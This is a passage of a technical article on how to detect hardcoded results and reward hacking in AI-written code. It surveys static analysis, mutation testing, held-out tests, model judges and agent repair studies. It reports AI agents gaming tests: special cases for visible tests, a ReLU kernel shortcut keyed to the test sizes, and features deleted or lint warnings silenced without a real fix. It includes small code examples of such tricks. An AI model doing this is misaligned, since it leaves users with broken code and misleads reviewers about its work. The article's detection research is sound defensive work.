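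This will produce many reports about correct code. Both branches of `status` return constants, and so do most branches that handle errors or empty inputs. When a branch covers only one input, the condition above holds automatically, since a function can't give two results for the same input. Both `if days == 0: return 0` and `if (days, daily_rate) == (3, 1.5): return 4.5` meet the condition.

When a branch covers a single input, an analyser can compare its answer with what the rest of the function would return for that input. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of agents solving contest problems in different languages, contains a suitable case. GPT-5.5 worked out a nearly correct rule, found that it failed one visible test, and added a condition that matched exactly that test. People inspected each solution that an AI judge flagged as suspicious and found only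 two such cases, both on the same problem. If an analyser deleted the added condition and ran the rule on that input, the answers would differ. A difference isn't conclusive, because some rules have real exceptions, but it directs the reviewer to the input in question. If the answers match, the special case is redundant and probably harmless.

### A shape check in front of a correct kernel

A hardcoded shortcut doesn't have to return a constant. The fastest kernel that Zhang and colleagues saw in their study of KernelBench returned its input. The task was to compute ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, for a table of 4,096 by 393,216 numbers. GPT-5.5's solution works like this:

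```python
def forward(self, x):
    if x.size(0) == 4096 and x.size(1) == 393216:
        return x
    return fast_relu_cuda(x)
```

KernelBench draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1. None are negative, so ReLU leaves them unchanged, and a solution that just returns `x` gives the right answer. This solution appeared to run 374 times as fast as PyTorch under the standard evaluation, but it failed when Zhang and colleagues reversed the signs of the inputs.

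Dependence analysis can't find the shortcut, because the output depends on every number in `x`. The output even depends on more than it should, since the true ReLU ignores the size of a negative number. Value analysis can't find the shortcut either, because the result isn't constant.

Literal matching does work here, because both sizes occur in the code that generates the test data, and 393,216 is unlikely to occur in the solution by chance. But fixed sizes are normal in GPU kernels, as the loop with 64 rounds shows, so a match only gives the reviewer a place to look. The reviewer then has to determine whether the code uses the size to calculate faster, as the loop does, or to decide whether to calculate at all, as the ReLU solution does.

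The solution also contains a correct kernel, which a reviewer can use to check the shortcut. For a single number, the question for a solver is whether any $x$ satisfies

$$x \neq \max(x, 0)$$

A tool that compares the two branches would immediately find an input on which they differ, such as $x = -1$. This comparison checks whether the branches compute the same function, not whether a result depends on an input. The branches normally handle different sizes, so the tool has to ignore the size condition and give both the same numbers.

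Tests that vary only the size of the input miss the shortcut, because inputs of any other size go to the correct kernel. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the size fixed and changed the values.

They call this deliberate reward hacking because the model's prompt included the code that generates the test data, and the condition matches it exactly. This match is strong evidence that the model used the test set-up. They also argue that the model included the correct kernel to pass any test with a different size. That is less certain, since an honest programmer with a special case would also write a general version for everything else.

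### How much each input matters

The analyses so far give a yes-or-no answer for each input. Mazzucato and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit on how much an input can affect the result. They define two measures. Hold all the inputs except $i$ fixed at some setting $s$, and let $F_i(s)$ be the set of results the program can give as $i$ varies. Then

$$\text{Outcomes}_i = \sup_s |F_i(s)| \qquad \text{Range}_i = \sup_s \left(\max F_i(s) - \min F_i(s)\right)$$

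Outcomes counts the different results, and Range measures the distance between the largest and smallest. The symbol sup means the highest value over all settings. If a program always finishes and gives one result per input, an ignored input has an Outcomes of 1 and a Range of 0.

Their example is an aircraft alarm that rates the risk of a landing from 0 to 3. The angle is either −4, which is badly aligned, or 1, which is good. The speed is 1, 2 or 3:

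| | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle −4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Angle 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Varying the speed at an angle of 1 gives three results, 0, 1 and 2, so speed has an Outcomes value of 3 and a Range of 2. Varying the angle gives only two results at any speed, but at speed 1 they are 3 and 0, so the angle has an Outcomes value of 2 and a Range of 3. Speed therefore matters more than the angle by Outcomes but less by Range.

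Trying every input is impossible for most programs, so the analysis works backwards from the results. It groups the possible results into buckets, here one for each level of risk, and finds the inputs that could lead to each. Risk 3 requires an angle of −4, while risks 0, 1 and 2 require an angle of 1 and speeds of 1, 2 and 3 respectively. To measure the effect of speed, the analysis drops the conditions on speed. Three buckets then have the same condition, an angle of 1, so changing the speed could move the result between those three, and speed gets a value of 3. If the analysis drops the conditions on angle instead, risk 3 is possible at every speed and each other risk at only one. At most two buckets overlap at any speed, so angle gets a value of 2.

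When the analysis can't determine the inputs exactly, it includes too many. This can only add overlaps, so the true effect is never greater than the calculated limit. An input with a low limit must therefore have little effect, but one with a high limit may have a large or small effect. This suits a search for hardcoded results, where reports should be reliable even if the tool misses some cases.

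To see what the measures reveal about `late_fee`, suppose the number of days runs from 0 to 30 and the rate is 0.5, 1 or 1.5. These are the exact values:

| Version | Outcomes, days | Range, days | Outcomes, rate | Range, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `days * daily_rate` | 31 | 45 | 3 | 30 |
| Lookup table with two entries | 3 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| `return 4.5` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An independence check separates only the last row from the others. The quantitative measures also reveal a problem with the lookup table, because a fee charged by the day should take more than three values in a month. In the Open Library patch, `failed_deletes` could take only two values, no matter how many notes there were.

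However, the reviewer has to know how many outcomes to expect. Two are enough for `status` but too few for a fee. A table with hundreds of entries can have as many outcomes as a real calculation, and so can a correct formula with one special case for a faulty test. The ReLU shortcut also has many outcomes.

The choice of buckets also matters, because results in the same bucket count as one outcome. If each bucket covered 50 units of currency, all the correct fees from 0 to 45 would fall into the same bucket, and the correct function would look constant.

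Mazzucato and colleagues tried their prototype on a few short numerical programs. One came from a 2023 OpenAI presentation, in which GPT-4 Turbo wrote code to calculate one person's share of a holiday. With results grouped into 100-euro buckets, the analysis found that changing the cost of the flight could produce up to 17 outcomes, compared with up to 10 for the cost of the accommodation and 9 for the number of friends. The flight's larger effect fits what a user would expect, since friends share the accommodation but each pays for their own flight.

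The limits can also become too loose to help. When the angle in the landing example could be anything from −4 to 4, the analysis gave a value of 3 for both inputs on both measures. The prototype describes sets of inputs with shapes that have no gaps, so it could not separate the risky angles on either side of zero from the safe ones between them. Splitting the inputs at an angle of zero restored the difference between the results for angle and speed.

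### Proving that an input is used

A low limit can show that an input matters too little, but none of these analyses proves that an input matters at all. Urban and Müller suggest abstract dependency for this purpose. It looks for dependence between properties of values, such as whether a number is odd or even, instead of between the values themselves.

Suppose the library charges 3 per day, so the fee is `3 * days`. An odd number of days always gives an odd fee, and an even number gives an even one. No number is both odd and even, so the fee must depend on the days. The analysis can show this from these two cases alone, without trying specific numbers of days.

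The reverse doesn't hold, as the earlier example of `2 * days` showed, so abstract dependency can prove that a program uses an input but not that it ignores one. The usage analysis can prove only that a program ignores an input. If neither analysis proves anything about an input, the program may or may not use it.

Two ordinary runs with different results also prove that a function uses an input, and are easier to set up, but a proof that uses properties can cover many inputs at once. The same reasoning applies to ranges. At a rate of 1.5, the correct function returns a fee between 1.5 and 15 for one to ten days, and between 30 and 45 for twenty to thirty days. These fee ranges don't overlap, so any number of days in the first group gives a different fee from any number in the second.

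The two-entry lookup table fails this stronger check. It returns 0 for most numbers of days in the first group and for all numbers in the second, so the results overlap. A slightly better fake would pass, such as one that charges 4.5 for up to ten days and 30 for anything longer. Urban and Müller left developing such an analysis to future work.

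## What do test runs and model reviewers find that static analysis misses?

Running a function can show that an argument affects the output even when a static analyser can't examine all the code, and it can show that a result is wrong. Model reviewers, which are language models that read code or a record of an agent's work, can recognise a lookup table as a cheat even though its output depends on its input. Neither test runs nor model reviewers can prove that a function ignores an argument.

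### Changing one argument

A tester can carry out the two-run check without a solver by calling the function twice, changing one argument and keeping the rest the same:

```python
late_fee(3, 1.5)
late_fee(4, 1.5)
```

If two calls to `late_fee` that differ only in `days` return different fees, the fee depends on `days`. This test works even if `late_fee` returns `money.multiply(days, daily_rate)` and the analyser has no code for `money`. If a taint search with CodeQL's defaults has reported such a function as hardcoded, results of 4.5 and 6 from the two calls show that the report is wrong.

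*Detecting Information Flow by Mutating Input Data* (Mathis, Avdiienko and colleagues, 2017) applied this idea to Android apps. Its tool, MutaFlow, runs an app normally and then again with one piece of private data changed, such as the phone number. If the change alters something the app sends out, MutaFlow reports a flow. In one example, the app passes the phone number through a function written in C, which the static tool FlowDroid cannot analyse. On 20 real apps, MutaFlow found 75 flows that FlowDroid missed. It also avoids some false reports. For `b = zero() * a`, where `zero()` always returns 0, a static tool would report a possible flow from `a` to `b`, but MutaFlow would not, because changing `a` never changes `b`.

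If anything besides the input changed between two runs, a difference in their outputs doesn't prove that the output depends on the input. MutaFlow therefore runs the original app at least twice and ignores outputs that differ between those runs. Two runs may miss some of these outputs. The version of `late_fee` that picks at random between 4.5 and 6 returns the same fee twice in a row half the time, so a tester should fix the random seed or repeat the call more often.

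### How many inputs are enough

If the outputs agree, the tester has to try more inputs. Suppose a fraction $p$ of inputs exposes a fault and the tester draws $n$ inputs at random. Each input misses the fault with probability $1 - p$, so all of them miss it with probability

$$(1 - p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of detection, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1 - p)}$$

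With $p$ = 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 inputs.

| Share of inputs that expose the fault | Random inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula applies to the two-run check if $p$ is the share of input pairs that give different results. If 299 random pairs all agree, this suggests that the function ignores the argument but doesn't prove it, because the argument may still matter in fewer than about 1% of pairs.

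The value of $p$ depends on the fault and on how the tester draws the inputs. Almost any input outside a two-entry lookup table exposes the table. A special case for two days at a rate of 1.5 is harder to find. With 0 to 30 days and three possible rates, it affects one of 93 inputs, and a random search needs 278 draws for a 95% chance of finding it. Testing each of the 93 inputs once takes less time and is certain to find it.

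No number of draws between 0 and 1 can expose the ReLU shortcut in KernelBench, because the shortcut is correct for every number in that range, so $p$ is zero. Mathis and colleagues give an example in which private data reaches the output only if a hash of the input equals one particular value. If the hash has 32 bits and spreads its values evenly, a random search needs about 13 billion inputs, although anyone reading the code would notice the condition at once.

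### New inputs and right answers

The test inputs also have to be new to the agent, which rules out worked examples from the task description. A lookup table with entries for three and four days returns the correct fees of 4.5 and 6, but it returns 0 for five and six days, when the fees should be 7.5 and 9.

The two-run check can show that an input affects the output, but not that the output is correct. For example, `return days + daily_rate` gives 4.5 for three days and 5.5 for four, so the check correctly shows that `days` affects the output. To discover that the fee for four days should be 6, the tester needs either the correct answer or a rule that correct answers follow.

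One such rule is that doubling the number of days should double the fee. The sum breaks this rule because it gives 4.5 for three days and 7.5 for six. A function that always returns 4.5 also breaks it. Testers call this metamorphic testing, and it requires no expected answers. But a function that always returns 0 would satisfy the rule, so the tester should also check that the fee changes with the number of days.

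### Could the existing tests have caught a constant?

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes faulty copies of the program, called mutants, and checks whether the tests fail on them. In the extreme form, the tool replaces a function's whole body with a constant:

```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    return 0.0
```

If the tests still pass after a function's body is replaced with a constant, they could not have caught a function hardcoded to return that constant. In *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016) called a method "pseudo-tested" if the tests run it but still pass when its logic is removed. For methods that return a value, they tried two constants, such as 0 and 1 for whole numbers, in case one of them happened to be the right answer. If the tests pass with only one of the two constants, *Extreme mutation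 testing in practice* (2021) classes the method as partially tested.

Niedermayr and colleagues examined 14 Java projects. On average, 11.41% of the methods analysed were pseudo-tested in projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 35.48% were with system tests, which run much of the program and compare the end result. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) repeated the study on 21 Java projects and found pseudo-tested methods in all of them. They made up 2,540 of the 28,808 methods (9%), with rates from 1% to 46% per project.

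One such method, in the text-encoding library Apache Commons Codec, decides whether two names have the same encoding. Its test called it on a list of name pairs but never checked the answers, so a method that always returned `true` would have passed. When Vera-Pérez and colleagues added the missing check, they found that the first pair in the test data was wrong.

Not every pseudo-tested method needs attention. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 of them with developers, who considered only 30 worth more testing.

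The usual constants can also miss hardcoded results. The library's only test requires `late_fee(3, 1.5)` to equal 4.5. Bodies that return 0 or 1 fail it, so the function counts as tested, but `return 4.5` passes. A reviewer should therefore use the tests' expected values as the constants. A function that returns a single test's expected value will always pass that test. Two tests that require different fees rule out every constant, but not a lookup table.

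*Descartes* (2018) describes the tool that Vera-Pérez and colleagues used to automate the replacement for Java. Their study excluded methods that already returned a literal constant, so the same settings would skip the bare-return `late_fee`.

Agents can write the missing tests, with mixed results. *LoLBench* (2026) started with tests that caught 1,031 of 1,688 mutants of its reference solutions (61%). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote tests aimed at the remaining mutants, which raised the total to 1,620 (96%). Agents did much worse with only a specification. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), one agent's tests caught 25.5% of the mutants. They missed one fault that appeared only with two input files because they always ran the program with one. Human tests have gaps too, and *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (2026) found Claude's tests broadly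 comparable to those in two human-written collections. All three papers used mutants to measure tests in general, so their scores don't measure how often tests catch constant outputs.

### Tests aimed at one submission

A reviewer can look at a submission and write tests for its likely faults, instead of improving the tests in advance. Yao and colleagues automated this in TestJack, the audit that found the constant failure count in the Open Library patch.

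An AI agent sets up three copies of the project, one with the submission, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It breaks the task description into separate requirements, checks which of them the benchmark's tests cover, and looks for code those tests never run. For each suspected fault, it writes a test that must pass on the reference solution and fail on the submission. A second agent then rejects any test that checks for something the task doesn't require, judging this from the task description and not from the reference solution.

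Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 submissions that had passed their benchmark's own tests, and refuted 1,545 of them:

| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |
| All | 4,487 | 1,545 | 34.4% |

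The 34.4% counts failures of all kinds, so it is not a rate of hardcoding. In one failure, the code gave wrong results when a program assigned a reversed list back to itself, a case the agent had probably overlooked. Another looks deliberate. The visible test required some compressed data to be smaller than a comparison file, so the submission cut off the end of the data, which made it unreadable. An independence check would report neither failure, because both outputs depend on the input.

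Running each new test on the reference solution is essential because models often write faulty tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write tests to block known wrong solutions, and 65 of 105 failed on the correct solution. One of the failing tests expected a function that encodes HTML to decode it. A model judge that only read the tests had approved enough of them to declare 10 of 11 tasks repaired. After Rajan discarded the tests that failed on the correct solution, 3 repairs remained. Letting the model try again raised the number to 9.

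Looking at the submission also matters. Yao and colleagues compared TestJack with SWE-ABS, which strengthens a benchmark's tests before seeing any submissions. On three of the benchmarks, SWE-ABS caught only 9.9% of the submissions that TestJack refuted. Another version of TestJack audits a few submissions per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others. It caught 72.4% of those submissions at about 15% of the cost, but the full audit confirmed only about half of its refutations.

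Outside benchmarks, a reviewer seldom has a reference solution, because someone who already had one would not need the agent to write the code. The reviewer can still write tests from the task description, but has to work out the expected results independently.

### Held-out tests and model judges on the same code

Gabor and colleagues compared two detectors in EvilGenie. The first flags any submission that passes every visible test but fails at least one held-out test. The second is a model judge that reads the problem statement and the submitted code.

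The held-out tests flagged 14 submissions by the three commercial agents. Seven were hardcoded, three were heuristic solutions, and four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one missed an unusual case. According to the published percentages, the agents hardcoded 13 submissions in total, so this method missed six. Three of those had failed a visible test, so the method didn't consider them. The other three, all on ambiguous problems, passed every test. Held-out tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions to unambiguous problems because the test data happened to suit them.

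Gabor and colleagues tried seven models as judges on 308 submissions by Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which they counted as reward hacking. The table shows four of the judges:

| Judge | False alarms, unambiguous problems | Misses, unambiguous problems | False alarms, ambiguous problems | Misses, ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 (new) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
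| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

On unambiguous problems, the better judges made almost no mistakes, and held-out tests added very little. GPT-5's two misses were both on a problem with an incorrect test. The judges don't see the tests, so special handling of the case it tests could look like an honest error.

These results probably overstate the judges' accuracy. People reviewed submissions that a judge or an automatic check had flagged and only spot-checked the rest, so a hack that escaped every detector could have gone uncounted. Contest solutions are also short. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, used GPT-5 as a judge on longer and more complex tasks. Gabor and colleagues report that GPT-5's false alarm rate was 4.6% on those tasks and 1% in EvilGenie, and that its miss rate was 16.7% in both.

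Held-out tests also cost less to run than a judge, and an agent can't influence them by writing misleading comments in its code. But they measure whether the code works, so they can miss cheating. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recorded 173,561 attempts by the small model Qwen3-8B to solve contest problems. In 150 attempts where the model could not change the tests, it took a shortcut, such as hardcoding an output or adding a special case, and still passed all the hidden tests.

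### Which hacks do model reviewers recognise?

Model judges do worse on long records of an agent's work, called trajectories. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduced TRACE, a set of 517 trajectories. Of these, 249 are benign and the rest contain one or more of 54 kinds of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 generated the trajectories, and three software engineers checked them.

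GPT-5.2, the best detector, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged one trajectory at a time. Macro F1 balances false alarms against misses and averages the results for hacks and benign trajectories, so it isn't the share of hacks found. A detector that called all 517 trajectories benign would score about 33%. Claude Opus 4.5 never raised a false alarm but missed most of the hacks. When the models compared several trajectories at once, GPT-5.2's score rose to 63% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 34 percentage points.

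Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well the models identified the kind of hack after detecting one. The scores were between 0.6 and 0.95 for mechanical tricks, such as modifying tests or writing code for specific test cases. They were between 0 and 0.4 for hacks that depend on context, such as using leaked information, misusing a tool or padding code to make it look better.

Models recognise hardcoded results well when the code singles out test inputs. But TRACE also lists hardcoded values under "degenerate implementations", which models tended to dismiss as poor engineering. Models were more lenient if the user in the trajectory had accepted the work or the agent had been open about its flaws, so they might well excuse a constant labelled "simplified for now". They did better when they quoted the suspicious code and worked out what it would do.

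Newer models still make mistakes, particularly on long tool-using trajectories. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly cheap models in October 2026 on six collections of hacked and clean responses, including TRACE. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962, which means it gave a random hacked response a higher score than a random clean one 96.2% of the time. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and METR's MALT, the two collections with long tool-using trajectories, than on the others.

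The same four models correctly classified 98% to 100% of responses in the category for tampering with the scoring code and 79% to 92% in the category that includes hardcoded lookups. Their accuracy was lowest for exploiting the test environment, at 54% to 72%, but that category had at most 43 examples.

When hacks are rare, even a judge with a low false alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean responses. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions were hardcoded, which is within the range EvilGenie found on unambiguous problems. A judge with that false alarm rate would raise about 22 false alarms and find at most 10 real cases. GPT-5 Nano, which flagged 35% of clean responses, would raise about 350 false alarms.

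A model judge's accuracy also depends on the information it receives. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a model 40 trajectories, each with its task description and final outcome, but without the grader's code or a record of what happened outside the agent's view. The model was right 36.4% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

Jiang and colleagues' detector combined 22 static features of the finished files with other evidence, including the numerical states inside the agent's model as it wrote the code. The static features were based on the syntax tree and on literals that match the visible tests. When comparing attempts at the same problem, the detector scored a shortcut above an honest attempt 99.7% of the time on average. That figure is probably a poor estimate for hardcoding, because 98.2% of the shortcuts in test problems with editable tests involved changing the tests. The method also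 needs the model's internal states, which a customer reviewing code from a commercial agent doesn't normally have, although the static features need only the submitted files and the visible tests.

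## What happens when findings are used to block or repair AI-written changes?

A team can use a finding to block a change until a person has looked at it, or send the finding to the agent so it can repair the change. Agents fix many more defects when they receive findings, but they sometimes clear a finding without fixing the fault behind it. If hardcoded results are rare, most of the changes that even a fairly accurate check blocks will be correct.

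### What free analysers found in 25 faulty changes

In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) tested detection and repair on 30 pull requests (proposed code changes) across ten open-source projects. Of these pull requests, 25 contained a total of 31 planted defects. The defects were mostly violations of a project's own rules, such as a new command without its required test, not hardcoded return values. Wynter's company sells CodeAssure, the checker under study.

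Nine free analysers in their default or standard configuration together detected 8 of the 31 defects. The Rust compiler and its linter found six of those, three only because a forbidden dependency created a cycle that broke the build. Five tools, including Ruff and ESLint, found nothing. CodeAssure detected all 31, though seven only in part, but its configuration included each project's rules. Wynter therefore concludes that the comparison shows the value of knowing a project's rules, not that CodeAssure is the better general analyser.

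Searching for hardcoded results also requires knowledge of the project, because only the library can decide whether the fee should depend on the number of days.

### Repairing the fault or deleting the feature

Three Claude models each worked on every pull request five times in each of three set-ups, for 1,350 runs in all. In the first set-up, the agent was told only to review the change and fix any problems. In the second, it received CodeAssure's findings, each with a location and a repair goal, plus a warning if the agent had deleted a file that the pull request added. The third set-up was the same as the second but without the deletion warning.

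The table covers the faulty pull requests, with 125 runs per model and set-up. A run counts as repaired only if the defects are gone, the code compiles and the feature is still there.

| Model | Repaired, alone | Repaired, with findings and deletion check | Feature removed, alone | Feature removed, findings only | Feature removed, findings and deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | 13 | 19 | 7 |
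| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Repair rates rose by 43 to 48 percentage points when agents received the findings. The findings may not explain the whole gain, because these agents also had narrower instructions and could make a second attempt. General advice helped much less. Repair rates for Haiku and Sonnet did not change significantly when they received comments from Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer.

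Deleting a new file removes the feature along with any rule violation in the file. If scoring had counted only whether the defect was gone, Fable working alone would have scored 80% instead of 45%. Findings without the deletion check barely changed the number of removals for Sonnet and increased it for Haiku.

The deletion check detects only missing or emptied files, so it missed smaller deletions. In 21 Python runs across all the set-ups, the agent kept the file but deleted a validator that the pull request had added to check data, which also removed the forbidden import.

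Agents can also treat a list of findings as complete. One pull request broke four calls to the same function, and CodeAssure reported one of them. In four of five runs, Haiku fixed only that call, although it had repaired the defect in every run when it worked without CodeAssure's findings.

### Silencing an unused-parameter warning

Clearing an unused-parameter warning takes far less than deleting a file. Suppose a linter reports that the bare-return `late_fee` reads neither parameter, and an agent has to fix the warning:

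```python
def late_fee(days, daily_rate):
    _ = (days, daily_rate)
    return 4.5
```

The function now reads both parameters, so the warning disappears, but every borrower still owes 4.5. The reviewer is worse off because the only visible sign of the problem is gone.

Some linters recommend fixes of this kind. The warning from DCM's *avoid-unused-parameters* rule for Dart suggests removing the parameter, renaming it, "or referencing it in code". Biome's *noUnusedFunctionParameters* rule for JavaScript offers to add the usual underscore prefix to the parameter's name.

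The evidence that agents silence these warnings is indirect. SkillsMP's *fix-lint-errors*, a set of instructions for coding agents, tells them to remove unused variables "rather than prefixing with underscore", which suggests that its writers had seen agents add underscores. thai-lint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* looks for comments that AI agents add to switch off a warning without an approved reason. Neither source reports how often agents silence warnings, and neither mentions meaningless reads of a parameter.

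In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) studied another kind of warning, giving three models security alerts while the models wrote code. On tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag their solutions, the alert disappeared but the program stayed insecure in about 9% to 12% of cases. Some of those programs may have had a second, unrelated weakness.

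Models can also follow a warning that is wrong for the task. In another benchmark used by Lunghi and colleagues, a server had to accept connections from outside its container, but a Semgrep rule warns against that setting. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though the prompt told them to follow a recommendation only if it didn't conflict with the task. Similarly, an agent warned about unused parameters might add an incorrect charge to the library's function for children's books, which correctly returns 0 for any arguments. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out such warnings before the model receives them. They tested models without the tools of a full coding agent, which might respond differently.

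Fixing ordinary lint warnings can also break code. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LintEval*, asked models to clear the warnings in 13,061 programs that passed their tests. After GPT-5.4-mini's edits, only 68.3% still passed. In the programs that still passed, it had cut warnings by 90.4%.

A superficial change can also improve a score. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) told agents which of their functions had too many paths. The agents reduced the share of complexity in large functions, but much of the reduction came from splitting functions. For three of the four models, putting single-use functions back into their callers removed more than half the gain on one benchmark and more than 80% on another. The feedback had no detectable effect on how many held-out tests each model's code passed.

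For hardcoded results, a team can make it harder to silence a warning without fixing the code by checking the repair with a different method from the one that raised the warning. An analyser that traces backwards from the return value skips the line `_ = (days, daily_rate)` and still reports both parameters. The agent could then return `4.5 + 0 * days`, which takes value analysis to detect statically, but either version would fail a held-out test that expects a fee of 15.

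A team also has to decide who may switch off a warning. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that decides whether a warning is a false alarm, then either fixes the code or adds a comment that suppresses the warning. This saves work when the agent judges correctly, but it lets an agent dismiss warnings about its own code. Abramov, a software developer, describes a lint rule that forbids programmers to suppress certain other rules, and recalls that a similar one at Facebook was very useful. With such a rule, an agent would need a person's approval to dismiss those warnings.

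### How many reports would be right?

Take some invented numbers. A team's agents change 1,000 functions, of which 10 are hardcoded. A check finds 80% of the hardcoded functions and wrongly flags 3% of the other 990. It therefore gives 8 true reports and about 30 false ones, so the share of reports that are right is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 10}{0.8 \times 10 + 0.03 \times 990} = \frac{8}{37.7} \approx 21\%$$

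The reports are still informative, since a flagged function is about 21 times as likely to be hardcoded as an average one. A reviewer could reasonably read all 38. But if the check blocked changes automatically, it would stop about 30 correct functions to catch 8 faulty ones.

The team can improve this by checking only the functions that the tasks asked for. Suppose there are 100 of these and they include 9 of the 10 hardcoded ones, because an agent gains most from a fixed answer in a function that the tests call:

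| | All 1,000 functions | The 100 requested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 10 | 9 |
| Correctly reported | 8 | 7.2 |
| Wrongly reported | 29.7 | 2.7 |
| Share of reports that are right | 21% | 73% |

The share of reports that are true improves only because the hardcoded results are concentrated in the requested functions. If only one of the 10 were in those functions, the check would give 0.8 true reports and 3 false ones, and the share would be 21% again.

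With this restriction, the check also misses the tenth hardcoded function, which might be a helper that always returns three as the number of days a book is late. An analysis that follows calls can often still catch it. If `late_fee` multiplies the helper's result by the rate, the analysis will find that `late_fee` itself ignores the number of days.

Real checks can be much less informative than the invented one. Lunghi and colleagues looked at working programs that DeepSeek-V4.1-flash wrote for the tasks that analysers tend to flag. Of the flagged programs, 47.6% were insecure, compared with 45.5% of all the programs, so a flag gave a reviewer almost no information about whether a program was secure.

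False reports can do more harm if they go to an agent instead of a person. Wynter's five correct pull requests give some idea of the risk. Agents working alone were told to review them and fix any problems. They changed correct code in 61 of 75 runs and deleted the feature in another 5. When CodeAssure had nothing to report, the agents changed nothing, though their instructions were also different.

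A slower second check can remove some of the false reports. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes EVIDENT, in which a language model finds the code relevant to a warning and prepares it for Frama-C's value analysis, which then determines whether the error is possible. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, EVIDENT removed 48.8% to 63.8% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. When the models made the final decision instead, every model dismissed some real bugs.

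### Can agents write a project's own checks?

Free analysers don't include checks for a project's own rules, so someone has to write them. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues) tested in October 2026 whether agents can write such checks reliably. Its 300 tasks come from known security faults in 167 open-source projects. In each task, the agent gets the faulty code, the patch that fixed it, and 50 minutes to write a checker for faults of that kind.

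The checker has to build, and it has to report the faulty version in a way that disappears in the fixed one. It must also raise few false alarms in the rest of the project and satisfy an AI judge that it captures the cause of the fault. He and colleagues tried seven models in three agent programs, with three attempts at every task:

| Result | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Checker builds, average | 78.25% |
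| Checker tells the faulty version from the fixed one, average | 73.65% |
| Checker passes everything, average | 32.30% |
| Checker passes everything, best combination (Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenCode) | 45.33% |

Most agents could therefore write a checker that worked on the example they had, but fewer than half of those checkers were good enough to use. Of the 4,360 failed runs that He and colleagues analysed, about 25% ran out of time, 21% misrepresented the fault and 16% raised too many false alarms. In another 3.6%, the checker fitted the particular patch too closely, much like code that hardcodes a result to pass a test.

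Giving a model instructions and example checkers seems to help a great deal. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 39.67% of the tasks with a library of them and 8.33% without it, though other conditions also differed between those runs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones in the study.

A check for ignored parameters should be easier to set up than a new security checker, because the analysis already exists. The library only has to list which results must depend on which parameters, as in SPARK's declarations. Following He and colleagues' method, it can then test the check on a hardcoded `late_fee`, which must trigger a report, and a correct one, which must not.

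### Which checks to run on every change

Lint rules and backward tracing are fast enough to run on every change. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every line a model wrote. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, this raised the average time per program from 1–3 seconds to 4–19 seconds, including the time to rewrite flagged code. They consider CodeQL too slow to run after every line, but a team could run it once per change. Comparing literals in the code with those in the tests should also be fast because it is a search for matching values, and so should basic constant propagation, which compilers do routinely.

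The next group of checks includes the solver's two-run check and test runs that vary one argument at a time. The solver needs a time limit because it may not reach an answer for a difficult function, and the test runs need a tester to choose realistic inputs. These checks therefore suit the functions that the task asked for.

Model reviewers, tests written for one submission and full proofs should come last, on functions that an earlier check has flagged. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) shows how long an AI audit can take. An agent compared a 717,000-line program with its specification 17 times. Each audit took 7 to 45 minutes, plus 15 to 60 minutes to write the corrections. Auditing a single function should take far less time.

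| Check | When to run it | Measured time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage analysis | every change | 0.08 to 0.19 seconds for programs of about 25 lines | Ferreira |
| Dependence graph that follows conditions | every change | 6.5 seconds for 180,000 lines, or 71 seconds with function summaries | Scholz and colleagues |
| AI audit against a specification | suspected functions | 7 to 45 minutes for 717,000 lines | *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* |
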